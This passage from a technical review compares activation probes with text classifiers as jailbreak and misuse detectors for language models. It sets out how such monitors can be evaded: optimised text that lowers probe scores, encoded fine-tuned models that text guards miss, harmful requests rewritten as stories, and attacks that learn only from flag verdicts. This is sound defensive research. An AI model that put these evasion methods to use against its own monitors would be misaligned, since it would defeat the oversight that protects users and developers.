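A few safe and unsafe prompts are enough to choose the layers. Jiang and colleagues compare the average signal for the two groups and keep the range of layers where the gap is larger than at the final layer. The gap tends to grow through the middle of the model and shrink towards the end. The detector's score is the area under the curve of $F_\ell$ over the chosen layers, and a high score marks a prompt as unsafe. The operator doesn't have to train any weights but does need access to the activations and the unembedding matrix.

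The weakness of this approach is that it measures an inclination to refuse, which is what a jailbreak tries to suppress. Jiang and colleagues found that the signal is weaker and peaks later for jailbreaks than for direct harmful questions. Their method therefore depends on some of that signal surviving in the middle layers.

A model's inclination to refuse is also distinct from other internal signs of harm. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe on the first few tokens of the answer. In six of seven models, the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and the refusal direction was below 0.04, about what would be expected for two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions. Activations can apparently indicate that a model is producing something harmful even when they show little sign that it will refuse, and a trained probe can use this information where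 a refusal detector cannot.

### Detectors of unusual activations

An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks at all. The developer records activations on ordinary traffic and raises an alarm when new ones fall too far outside the normal range. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, D, which takes into account how much the activations normally vary in each direction:

$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^\top C^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

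Here μ is the average of the normal activations, and C is their covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. For a layer of width 5,376, the developer would need more than 5,376 harmless examples just to invert C, and many more to estimate it reliably. Companies have plenty of harmless traffic, so data is less of a problem here than for detectors that need examples of attacks.

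A simpler version monitors only one direction. *SteeringFrames* (2026) studies frames, which are small trained changes that steer the behaviour of a model that accepts images. The detector raises an alarm when the activations at the prompt's last token fall outside their normal range along the chosen direction, with limits set to allow 5% false alarms. It flagged 91% to 100% of 96 prompts when it monitored the direction a frame had been trained to exploit. When it monitored a random direction, the typical rate was between 6% and 49%, depending on the frame. The detector needs little data, but it works much better if the defender already knows which direction an attack will use.

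A related method compares a prompt's activations with two averages, one for attacks and one for harmless prompts. *SALLIE* (2026) reproduces one such method, EEG-Defender, which calculates both averages at each of the first 24 layers of a 32-layer model. Like a probe, this method needs examples of attacks, but it requires far less fitting. All of these methods require access to the model's activations.

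Anomaly detectors could in principle catch attacks that nobody has thought of. But unusual requests are often harmless, such as those in a rare language or a strange file format, and a harmful question asked plainly may look ordinary. A 5% false alarm rate would be far too high for blocking users, although it might be tolerable in the first stage of a cascade.

### New models, new data and long inputs

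A company that uses someone else's model through an online service normally receives only text, so it cannot build these detectors unless the provider cooperates. The provider has to repeat the work for each new model, and if the width changes, the old w has the wrong number of entries.

Small updates may be less disruptive. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families and applied them unchanged to two successors, a reasoning model and a chat model. The probes ranked harmful and harmless prompts about as well as before, although the direction that best separates the two had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The old and new directions were still similar, with a cosine of at least 0.82. This is encouraging for companies that update a model often, but the result covers only simple probes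 on related open models.

A threshold is less likely than a direction to work on new prompts. The same study found that a threshold set on one collection of prompts did not carry over to another, and that on a new collection the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on broad data for a Llama model blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Developers therefore have to set the threshold on traffic similar to what the detector will receive, and check it again when the model or the traffic changes.

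Long inputs are a problem mainly during training. In a model with the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, a prompt of a million tokens would produce about 11 gigabytes of activations per layer at two bytes per number, or about 670 gigabytes for all 62 layers. Kramár and colleagues could not fit even one layer's activations from their long prompts into their processors' memory, and had to load them piece by piece. Training an attention probe this way took 22 times as much computation as training on short prompts. It solved the dilution problem, as the probe then missed only 1.3% of the attacks in long prompts. The windowed attention probe came close to this with the ordinary amount of computation, because it does the same calculation on ten tokens whether they are in a short message or deep inside a long one.

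## Why activations might be harder to disguise than text

In its post on the later Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote that attackers can trick a model's final output, but that "it's much harder to manipulate its internal representations". The post gives no measurement to support this comparison. The claim is plausible, but whether it holds depends on how the two kinds of detector differ for an attacker.

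### What the attacker has to achieve

Let x be any text the attacker can send, M(x) the model's answer, and h(x) the activations the model computes while reading x and writing the answer. U measures how useful the answer is for the harmful purpose, and D is the activation detector's score. An attacker can evade the detector if some x satisfies

$$U(M(x)) \ge u \quad\text{and}\quad D(h(x)) < \tau$$

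where u is the least usefulness that counts as harmful and τ is the detector's threshold. For a text classifier C, the conditions are

$$U(M(x)) \ge u \quad\text{and}\quad C(x, M(x)) < \tau_C$$

The attacker has to meet two conditions in both cases, so having two goals is not in itself a disadvantage of attacking an activation detector. But C is a separate network, and the attacker can look for text that changes its score while leaving the guarded model alone. D depends on the same numbers that the model uses to write its answer, so lowering D may spoil the answer. To compare the detectors, one can ask how useful an answer the attacker can still get while evading each of them:

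$$V_D = \max_{x:\,D(h(x))<\tau} U(M(x)), \qquad V_C = \max_{x:\,C(x,M(x))<\tau_C} U(M(x))$$

With both thresholds set to the same false positive rate, activations are harder to disguise if $V_D$ is clearly lower than $V_C$, or if finding a good $x$ takes much more work.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, describe two extremes. If harmful answers can come only from activations along a single direction, and the detector measures that direction, evasion is impossible. If many different regions of activation space lead to harmful answers, the detector may cover only some of them. They write the attacker's task as minimising a sum of two losses:

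$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{beh}}(M(x)) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{obf}}(h(x))$$

The first loss is small when the model gives the desired answer, the second is small when the detector's score is low, and λ sets the balance between them.

For a linear probe with direction w, a little geometry makes the conflict more exact. Suppose that the attacker can shift the activations by a small step of length L, and that the answer's usefulness depends on movement along some direction g. If θ is the angle between w and g, the largest drop in the probe's raw score that leaves the answer unaffected is

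$$L\,\lVert w\rVert\,\sin\theta$$

If the angle between the probe's direction and the direction the answer depends on is zero, the attacker cannot lower the score without affecting the answer. At 60 degrees, the attacker can still achieve 87% of the drop that would be possible if the answer didn't matter. Real answers depend on many directions at once, and attackers can change activations only through their choice of words, so they won't be able to make many of these changes. Still, lowering the score conflicts strongly with preserving the answer only if the probe reads something the model needs for that answer. Ordinary probe training finds a direction that separates the training examples, whether or not the model uses it.

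### The model has to understand the request

The best argument for activation detectors is that the guarded model has to decode a disguised request to give a useful answer, even if the text classifier cannot decode it. So whenever a disguise succeeds, the model's activations should contain the request's meaning, perhaps in much the same form as if the user had asked plainly.

Sel, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trojan-Speak* on models they had fine-tuned to communicate in a code. This takes more access than an ordinary user has, because it requires a fine-tuning service, which some companies sell to customers who want a customised model. The text classifier Qwen3Guard let through 99.2% of 1,280 encoded answers, and two others, Llama Guard 4 and Anthropic's biology classifier, let through all of them.

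The researchers then trained probes on activations from every layer, using only plain text. The harmful examples were 1,273 questions about hazardous biology, and the harmless ones were 1,140 questions from a general test of 57 subjects. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, all encoded. With the original models, which could not decode this text, the probes' AUC was between 0.27 and 0.46, worse than chance. With the fine-tuned models, it was between 0.97 and 0.99 for every model size and both types of probe.

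An AUC of 0.27 on 200 examples is too far below 0.5 to be chance. The probes were probably reacting to some surface feature of the encoded text and ranking the examples the wrong way round. That makes the later result more convincing, because the surface of the text had not changed. After the model learned to decode the text, probes that had never been trained on the code could identify the content.

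*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with five other ciphers on Llama-3.1-8B. The probe had an AUC of about 0.60 before the model learned the ciphers and up to 0.99 afterwards, close to the 0.999 it reached on plain text. The two papers share several authors, so this result extends the finding more than it independently checks it.

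Sel and colleagues also tried to make the fine-tuned model harder to monitor by changing its training data in three ways, but the AUC stayed at 0.97 or above each time. Adding filler to dilute the signal did not hide it either, because the harmful pattern persisted in the activations at the filler tokens. These results are encouraging, but none of the attempts used the probe's score to guide the search for a better disguise, as a serious attacker would.

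The experiment used only 100 harmless test examples, which is too few to estimate recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Recall at that rate could be poor despite an AUC of 0.98. The training data also contrasted dangerous biology with general knowledge, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising biology. Sel and colleagues included a comparison with harmless biology to check for this. But even a probe that recognised only the subject would support the main point, because the classifiers could not recover the subject from the encoded text.

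It is less clear whether the result extends to codes that a user explains in a prompt. Thousands of training examples may teach a model to convert coded text into the internal representation it normally uses for the plain text. But a model following unfamiliar instructions may decode a few words at a time, so the meaning might appear only briefly or at a few tokens.

A detector can also fail when the activations contain the information it needs. To explain how to make a toxin, a model has to represent the substances and the steps, but not that the toxin is dangerous or that the model ought to refuse. The detector has to connect the content to the harm, and its training examples cover only some of the possible content. The content also has to be in a form the detector can use. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of text guards, points out that a linear probe recovers encoded content only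 if the activations carry it in a linearly accessible form. The study also distinguishes guards that fail to decode a harmful text from those that decode it and let it through anyway.

A model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak succeeds. *HARC* (2026) compared the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and found that they diverge in certain layers. It found a similar structure in five model families. The paper proposes that some jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, whether or not the harm signal is present. If that signal usually survives, a probe can use it to detect these jailbreaks, but the hypothesis doesn't establish how often it survives.

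### Text that distracts only the classifier

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the text added in Boundary Point Jailbreaking steers the classifier, while the guarded model ignores it and answers the question. This fits their finding that the attack reduced Claude Opus 4.6's performance by only 2% at maximum effort. If the model does ignore the added text, its activations during the question and answer should be close to what they would be without it, so a probe should still detect the harm.

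This hypothesis depends on another hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues measured answer quality, not activations. A model computes the activations at each token partly from earlier tokens, so added text can shift those activations even if the answer hardly changes. Some of that shift may lie along the probe's direction.

Added text can hide an injected instruction from a probe without stopping the model from following it, at least when an attacker designs the text to do so. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a probe on one layer of a model that detected every injected instruction in a test set at a 5% false positive rate. The researchers then used gradients to find added text that lowered the probe's score while the model kept obeying the injected instruction, and the probe's recall fell to 47.5%.

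So the argument supports only the claim that there is no particular reason to expect text optimised against a text classifier to fool a probe as well. An attacker who knows about the probe will optimise against it too.

### Practising on a hidden model

An attacker can download an open text guard and practise on it in private for as long as necessary. Doing the same with a probe on Claude or GPT would require the model's weights, which are among their developers' most valuable secrets. Practising on a probe for another model would not help directly.

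But Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their text classifiers secret, so secrecy gives a probe an advantage over Llama Guard but not over the commercial classifiers it would replace. An attacker may not need the weights anyway. Davies and colleagues broke commercial classifiers knowing only whether each query was flagged, and a probe that blocks answers reveals the same information. The attacker could also collect those verdicts and train a text classifier to imitate them, since the guarded model and its probe together turn text into a score. How good the imitation would be needs to be tested.

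Hiding a probe's output from attackers might help more than hiding its weights. If the probe passes suspicious exchanges to another classifier instead of blocking them itself, attackers cannot easily tell when it has flagged something. A small text classifier used the same way would also have this advantage.

When the guarded model has open weights, an attacker can compute all its activations, train a probe on public examples of harm, and practise evading that probe. The company's probe may use different training data and layers, but the attacker's version is a realistic substitute.

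### Different mistakes

Even a probe that is no harder to fool than a text classifier could be worth adding if the two fail on different requests. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of harmful cases that the two detectors miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

$$m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. Two text classifiers fine-tuned from similar models on the same data are likely to share many weaknesses. A probe reads the activations of a different and usually larger model. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

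The prompt injection experiment gives a little evidence from an actual attack. The added text that halved the probe's recall lowered a separate text classifier's recall only from 62.5% on plain injections to 60.0%. But the classifier was weak to begin with, and the researchers had not tried to fool it.

However, the formula describes a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker who finds one that both detectors miss can keep using it. The defense then depends on whether any text fools both detectors and still gets a good answer, and on how long that text takes to find. Low correlation makes such text rarer but does not rule it out. The argument also only supports having two detectors, and it would hold equally well if the probe were the easier one to fool.

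### Whether harm has a single representation

The argument against activation detectors is that a model might represent harmful content in many ways, so training covers the common ones and attackers look for the rest. Bailey and colleagues think this is likely because they kept finding new ways past a probe after repeatedly retraining it.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for a common pattern in 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods. They trained probes on five open models to predict from the prompt's activations whether each attempt would succeed. On methods in the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% for three of the models. When they held out one method at a time, average accuracy on the unseen method was typically below 70%, and often below the 50% expected from guessing. A Mistral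 model with little safety training was the exception.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms. This is a problem for detectors that treat jailbreaking as one thing. It is weaker evidence against detecting harmful content, because every prompt in their dataset asked for something harmful and the probes predicted only whether the model would comply. Jailbreaks might prevent refusal in many different ways and still leave the model with a similar representation of the request.

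### Wording instead of meaning

A probe can also fail because it has learned to detect something other than harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, usually at the last token of the prompt. Each classifier learned to separate one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same collections, but the classifiers recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections. One of the worst results came from a 70-billion-parameter model, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

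To find out what the classifiers had learned, the researchers compared them with Naive Bayes, an old method that only counts words and short phrases. Naive Bayes mostly scored above 95% on the original collections, so wording alone was enough to tell them apart. Classifiers using activations from a model's first layer, where it has done very little processing, also scored 94% to 98%.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the harmful prompts so that they kept their grammar and length but asked for something innocent, such as how to make bread instead of a bomb. The classifiers still labelled 63% to 92% of these prompts harmful. When the researchers paraphrased the innocent prompts to remove the typical phrasing, the classifiers labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how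 to "kill" a computer program.

Wang and colleagues tried other layers, a small neural network in place of the linear classifier, and models without safety training. None of these changes fixed the problem. But when they asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models could distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the classifiers had not learned to use that ability.

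The training data probably explains much of this. Each collection contributed at most 500 prompts, and the harmful and harmless prompts differed in style as well as content, so training didn't make the detectors rely on meaning rather than wording. Companies can train on harmless questions from experts, harmful requests in many styles, and harmful and harmless prompts in matching formats. They can also ask the model about harm before reading its activations, as the suffix probe does.

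Training on more varied data does not remove the problem completely. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 collections totalling about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and prompt injections. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 on the usual test with held-out prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time. The chance of ranking a harmless prompt above a harmful one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points, and standard methods for making classifiers generalise better did not close the gap.

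Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts, which lost their value or even reversed their meaning when a particular collection was missing from training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time. A probe can easily exploit differences between collections when some contain only attacks and others only harmless text.

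Even carefully built probes can depend too much on a few words. He and colleagues found that probes trained with Anthropic's method of weighting tokens raised false alarms when harmless conversations contained biological terms, although the training data already included plenty of harmless material on the subject. They attributed this partly to the training method, which lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Their alternative averages the smoothed raw scores over the K highest-scoring windows:

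$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar z_t$$

With K set to 8, a single alarming term has less influence because the probe needs consistent evidence from several windows. He and colleagues also penalized uneven scores among the suspicious parts of harmless conversations. Together, these changes improved recall at a 1% false positive rate by about 36% over earlier probes of this kind, but false alarms remained a problem in long technical conversations. They acknowledge that an attacker could add harmless material to weaken the signal, but they did not test this.

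Text classifiers can also do much worse on new prompts, as Young found with Qwen3Guard, so poor generalisation is not a reason to prefer them in general. It does undermine the assumption that a detector captures meaning simply because it reads a capable model's activations.

### Simple detectors and requests that are harmless in themselves

A linear probe is also an easy target for an attacker who can compute gradients. Its raw score is a weighted sum, so the direction that lowers it fastest is the same everywhere in activation space. A probe that reads more layers has a longer sum, but the attacker still has only one number to push below a threshold. Finding words that move the activations in that direction is harder, but gradients through the guarded model help with this too.

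Large text classifiers also have gradients, and white-box attacks on them often succeed. Probes are a particular concern because they have so little capacity. A single linear probe divides activation space with one flat boundary, which may not be enough to separate harmful answers from harmless ones if the harmful answers can come from many separate regions. A larger detector could draw a more complicated boundary but would need more compute. For closed models, this objection applies mainly to insiders and testers with special access, since outsiders cannot compute the gradients.

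None of the arguments for activation detectors applies when the request is harmless in itself, such as one part of a divided task or a question about code that either a maintainer or an intruder might ask. The comprehension argument assumes the model must work out the harmful meaning, but it can answer these requests without doing so. Text classifiers have the same limitation, so these cases give no reason to prefer either kind of detector.

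### What each view predicts

The two views predict different results when detectors are tested at the same false positive rate against attackers with the same access.

| Test | If activations are harder to disguise | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| New disguises that the model can decode | The probe keeps most of its recall while text classifiers lose theirs | Both lose recall on unfamiliar disguises |
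| Text optimised against a text classifier | The probe's score barely changes | The probe's score falls as well |
| Attacks optimised against the probe | Answers get worse as the score falls, or the search takes far longer than against a text classifier | Answers stay useful at a similar cost |
| Retraining the probe on successful attacks | New attacks become rare | Attackers keep finding new ones |
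| Attacks optimised against both detectors | Evading both costs much more than evading the text classifier alone | The probe adds little to the cost |

Static tests can provide evidence on the first two rows, and the Trojan-Speak experiment favours activation detectors on the first. Testing the other three requires adaptive attacks. A probe could easily do well on new disguises and on text optimised against another classifier, then fail once someone optimises against the probe itself. Activations would then be harder to disguise than text only when attackers aren't targeting the probe.

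## Activation detectors and text classifiers on known jailbreaks

A static test is the easiest case for a probe because the attacker isn't trying to evade it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each tested probes and text classifiers on the same collections of attacks, and other researchers have done so with open models. In these tests, probes often perform nearly as well as text classifiers that need much more compute, but their results vary widely between collections.

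### Probes against text classifiers of different sizes

In a 2025 post, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers of four sizes, all trained on the same synthetic prompts about biological weapons. All the models came from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and the guarded model was the largest. The text classifiers used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the guarded model.

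The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts. About 4,000 were dangerous biology questions disguised in various ways, including ways that were absent from the training data. The other 2,500 came from people who had attacked Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. Many of the harmless prompts sounded harmful, so the detectors raised more false alarms than they would on ordinary traffic.

Recall at a single low false positive rate is a noisy measure, so the researchers combined the results for rates between 0.1% and 10%. Their score amounts to an average recall:

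$$\frac{1}{\ln 100}\int_{0.001}^{0.1} \text{recall}(f)\,\frac{df}{f}$$

Here f is the false positive rate. Dividing by f gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. A filter that blocks users has to operate at a false positive rate of 1% or lower, but an ordinary AUC gives the range from 0.1% to 1% less than a hundredth of the total weight.

The moving-average probe, which adds about 0.1% overhead, and the suffix probe both scored between the text classifiers with 2% and 9% overhead. The version with one retrained layer matched the text classifier with 25% overhead. The mean probe did worse than even the smallest text classifier. It has the same weights as the moving-average probe, so the difference between the two came entirely from how they combine token scores.

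The retrained layer matched some text classifiers on the test set but did noticeably worse than them on held-out synthetic data. Cunningham and colleagues think the layer coped better with unfamiliar attacks because it was built on a larger model. If so, part of the advantage of reusing the guarded model comes from its size, and a text classifier of the same size should have that advantage too, though it would need much more compute. The largest text classifier did score slightly higher than the retrained layer.

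Anthropic could also have made the small text classifiers stronger by training them for longer, so the 2% and 9% figures apply to these particular classifiers. A company that needed a text classifier that used very little compute might build a better one.

### An all-layer probe against Claude Haiku 4.5

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested a better probe, which read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They compared it with two exchange classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third of that size. They set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the WildChat conversations. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data.

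About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, which did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the one built on Haiku 4.5. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was harmful and the detector never flagged it. Refusals and useless answers therefore lowered the success rate for every detector, so the 1.4% figure does not mean that the probe caught 98.6% of harmful answers. The researchers also counted a flag anywhere in the answer as a successful defence, even if it came after most of the harmful content, and they acknowledge that this may understate the danger.

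The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, although Cunningham and colleagues give no figure. The matched thresholds hide this difference because they were set on WildChat, which consists mostly of general conversation. Two detectors can flag the same share of WildChat but very different shares of the questions that chemists and biologists ask. If the researchers had matched the detectors on scientific questions instead, the probe would have needed a higher threshold and would have missed more attacks.

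### Whether probes make different mistakes

To find out whether the detectors had trouble with the same attacks, Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges by each detector's score and compared the rankings. They used Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of exchange i, and n is the number of exchanges. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the Haiku classifier's.

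Detectors' results can be correlated because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this effect by repeating the same attack on a model with no detector. Across 100 harmful requests, success in one run had an average correlation of 0.62 with success in another. This effect cannot explain Anthropic's result, because every pair of detectors scored the same exchanges.

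Still, the lower correlation may come from the difference in underlying models rather than from reading activations. The probe relied on Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers came from two smaller models. A text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 might have correlated just as weakly with the smaller ones. Spearman's correlation also covers the whole range of scores, whereas a defender cares most about the few attacks that both detectors miss.

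Combining the detectors gives more direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues took a weighted average of the raw scores:

$$z = \alpha z_1 + (1-\alpha) z_2$$

The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either alone, and fewer than any other pair. Adding the smaller text classifier to the Haiku classifier helped only a little, although it took much more compute than adding the probe. The researchers chose the weighting α for each pair on the same attacks they used for testing, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so tuning explains little of that pair's improvement.

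### Published jailbreaks and stories

Google DeepMind's test compared probes with general models prompted to look for cyberattacks, instead of with fine-tuned text classifiers. Kramár and colleagues used the detectors to guard Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all the detectors read only the prompt. For further work, they selected the probe that applies attention within short windows. The table compares its results with those of two simpler probes and two prompted Gemini models.

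| Detector | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Existing jailbreaks missed | Stories missed | Escalating conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 26.3% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 75.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 8.2% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 19.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
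| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.1% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 20.9% |

The 17,108 existing jailbreaks were made by applying publicly known tricks to plain requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe missed far fewer of them than Flash did. The mean probe read the same layer as the selected probe but missed most of the jailbreaks. The moving-average probe did very well in the last three columns but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

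The selected probe and Flash each missed 8.6% of the plain requests. Wrapping requests of this kind in known jailbreaks left Flash's miss rate almost unchanged, at 8.7%, but cut the probe's to 2.4%. The jailbreaks apparently made the requests easier for the probe to detect, perhaps because the added text itself resembles an attack. A good score on known jailbreaks may therefore depend partly on clues that a new jailbreak would lack.

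The stories lacked such clues. To make them, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a narrative, and an automatic judge checked that the guarded model's answer was still harmful. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the 431 stories, about twice as many as Flash did. The margin of error for a sample that size is less than five percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the gap.

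The set that Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming" is closer to a static test, because the attacking model received no feedback from the probe on any of its stories. They originally let the attacking model make several attempts and learn after each one whether it had got past the monitor. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt, so they switched to a single rewrite, with general instructions that an automated search had improved. The probe's 42.5% is its miss rate on an unfamiliar style of writing, and an attacker who searched for its weaknesses would probably get past it more often.

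The detectors in the table also have different false positive rates. The prompted models give a yes or no, while each probe has an adjustable threshold. An earlier version of the study put more weight on avoiding false alarms, and the probe it selected flagged 0.21% of ordinary requests, close to Flash's 0.25%. At that threshold, the probe missed 7.7% of existing jailbreaks, slightly fewer than Flash did, and 69.6% of the stories. The probe's large lead on known jailbreaks therefore came mostly from a threshold that flags more requests. Even at the stricter threshold, the probe did clearly better on harmless short questions about security, flagging 2.0% of them compared with Flash's 14.1%.

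The probe missed about a quarter of the test conversations that escalated into an attack, possibly in part because only 41 of its 3,175 training prompts were conversations of this kind. Training it on more of them would probably help.

### High-stakes conversations

Outside the companies, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on a broader category, conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. Many of these conversations, such as a patient asking for medical advice, are not misuse. The study is therefore evidence about how well probes detect a conversation's subject rather than jailbreaks.

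McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The probes' average AUC was above 0.91, similar to that of text classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The strongest text monitors were larger general models given written instructions. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best text monitor caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither should block users by itself, despite the high AUC.

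As few as 32 labelled examples from a new collection improved the probe significantly, and with more examples it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. This is useful for a company that can label some of its own traffic. However, the researchers did not give the text classifiers the same extra training, so the result doesn't show that probes adapt better than text classifiers.

The study also gives some independent support for combining the two kinds of detector. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations that the probe scored nearest the middle of its range to a text classifier and averaged the two scores. The combination did better than the probe alone, even when the text classifier was a small one that did worse than the probe.

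The probe made some crude errors on handwritten examples. It rated a message about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding humour to a serious request, or placing the request after an innocent one, sometimes lowered its score. These examples are too few to give an error rate, but the probe's ratings evidently depended on individual words as well as on the situation they described.

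### Results on unfamiliar data

Comparisons from the second half of 2026 use smaller models and simpler probes than the companies' studies, but vary the data more deliberately. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same 100 harmful requests to test a middle-layer probe and a guard model with 8 billion parameters. They set the probe to flag 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but took the guard's verdicts as given. The guarded models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, both from 2023.

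| Detector and guarded model | Plain requests caught | Requests with added text caught |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model, either guarded model | 98% | 98% |
| Probe on Vicuna-7B | 89% | 22% |
| Probe on Llama-2-7B | 94% | 93% |

The added text was a single fixed string, not designed to fool the probe. With no detector in place, it raised the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 7% to 32%. Text that weakens a model's refusals must change the model's activations, and on Vicuna this change also made the probe miss most of the requests. The guard model never reads Vicuna's activations, so its result stayed the same. Relying on the guarded model's activations can therefore be a disadvantage, and a probe's recall on one model may not reliably predict its recall on another.

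*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a probe works on a subject missing from its training data. The probe is a simple one built from the average activations of a model with 1 billion parameters. After training on examples from a collection of cases about breaches of regulations, it had an AUC of 0.952 on new cases from that collection. Qwen3Guard scored 0.908 without any such examples, and Latent Policy Guard, which also takes the written rule as input, scored 0.943, about the same as the probe. When the researchers left the collection out of the probe's training data, its AUC fell to 0.783.

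They repeated the exercise with eleven collections, most of them about general safety, leaving out one at a time. The probe's average AUC on the unseen collection was 0.728, the same as that of a text classifier that only weighs how often words occur. The probe did far better than the word counter on the regulatory cases and worse on several others. But a probe can have a respectable average score without detecting much more overall than a word counter does.

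The benchmarks are partly responsible. Sadhu and colleagues could predict the labels well from word counts on four of seven public collections of compliance cases, without using the rule that someone had supposedly broken. Deleting the rule also didn't change the accuracy of any guard or probe they tested. These detectors recognised cases that sounded like violations, which was often enough to score well on a static benchmark.

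For a misuse filter, the most relevant change in test data is from broad collections of requests to harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. *The Entanglement Wall* tested probes on five open models. Their AUC was at least 0.996 on broad data but fell to between 0.70 and 0.86 on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests matched by topic. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in these pairs but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones. The probes had learned to recognise sensitive subjects much better than harmful purposes, which may also be why Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless science.

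Text classifiers that used only words and letter sequences also lost accuracy on the matched pairs, so the problem is not specific to activations. New probes trained on matched pairs could make the distinction again in all three models where the researcher tried this, so the activations contained the necessary information.

Some large differences in favour of probes come from comparisons with weak text classifiers. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, a probe for prompt injection had an AUC of 0.993 on difficult cases, while a small off-the-shelf text classifier had 0.709. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* reports that a probe reading a single token of the answer detected harm that Llama Guard 3 missed, but further tests in the paper suggest that on one model the probe was responding to superficial features of the text. Neither result is good evidence that a probe would beat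 a text classifier carefully trained for the same job.

### Attacks collected while people were trying to beat text classifiers

Even Anthropic's comparisons, which used strong text classifiers, may favour the probe because of how the company collected the attacks. The people who wrote the 2,500 human-made prompts in the 2025 test were trying to beat text classifiers, and most of the people who produced the 7,000 exchanges probably were too. They had no reason to look for weaknesses in a probe.

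In an extreme example of this bias, a text classifier and a probe each miss 5% of attacks, their misses are independent, and a tester collects only attacks that got past the text classifier. The two detectors are equally good, but on these attacks the text classifier catches none and the probe catches 95%. The figures would be reversed if the tester had collected only attacks that got past the probe.

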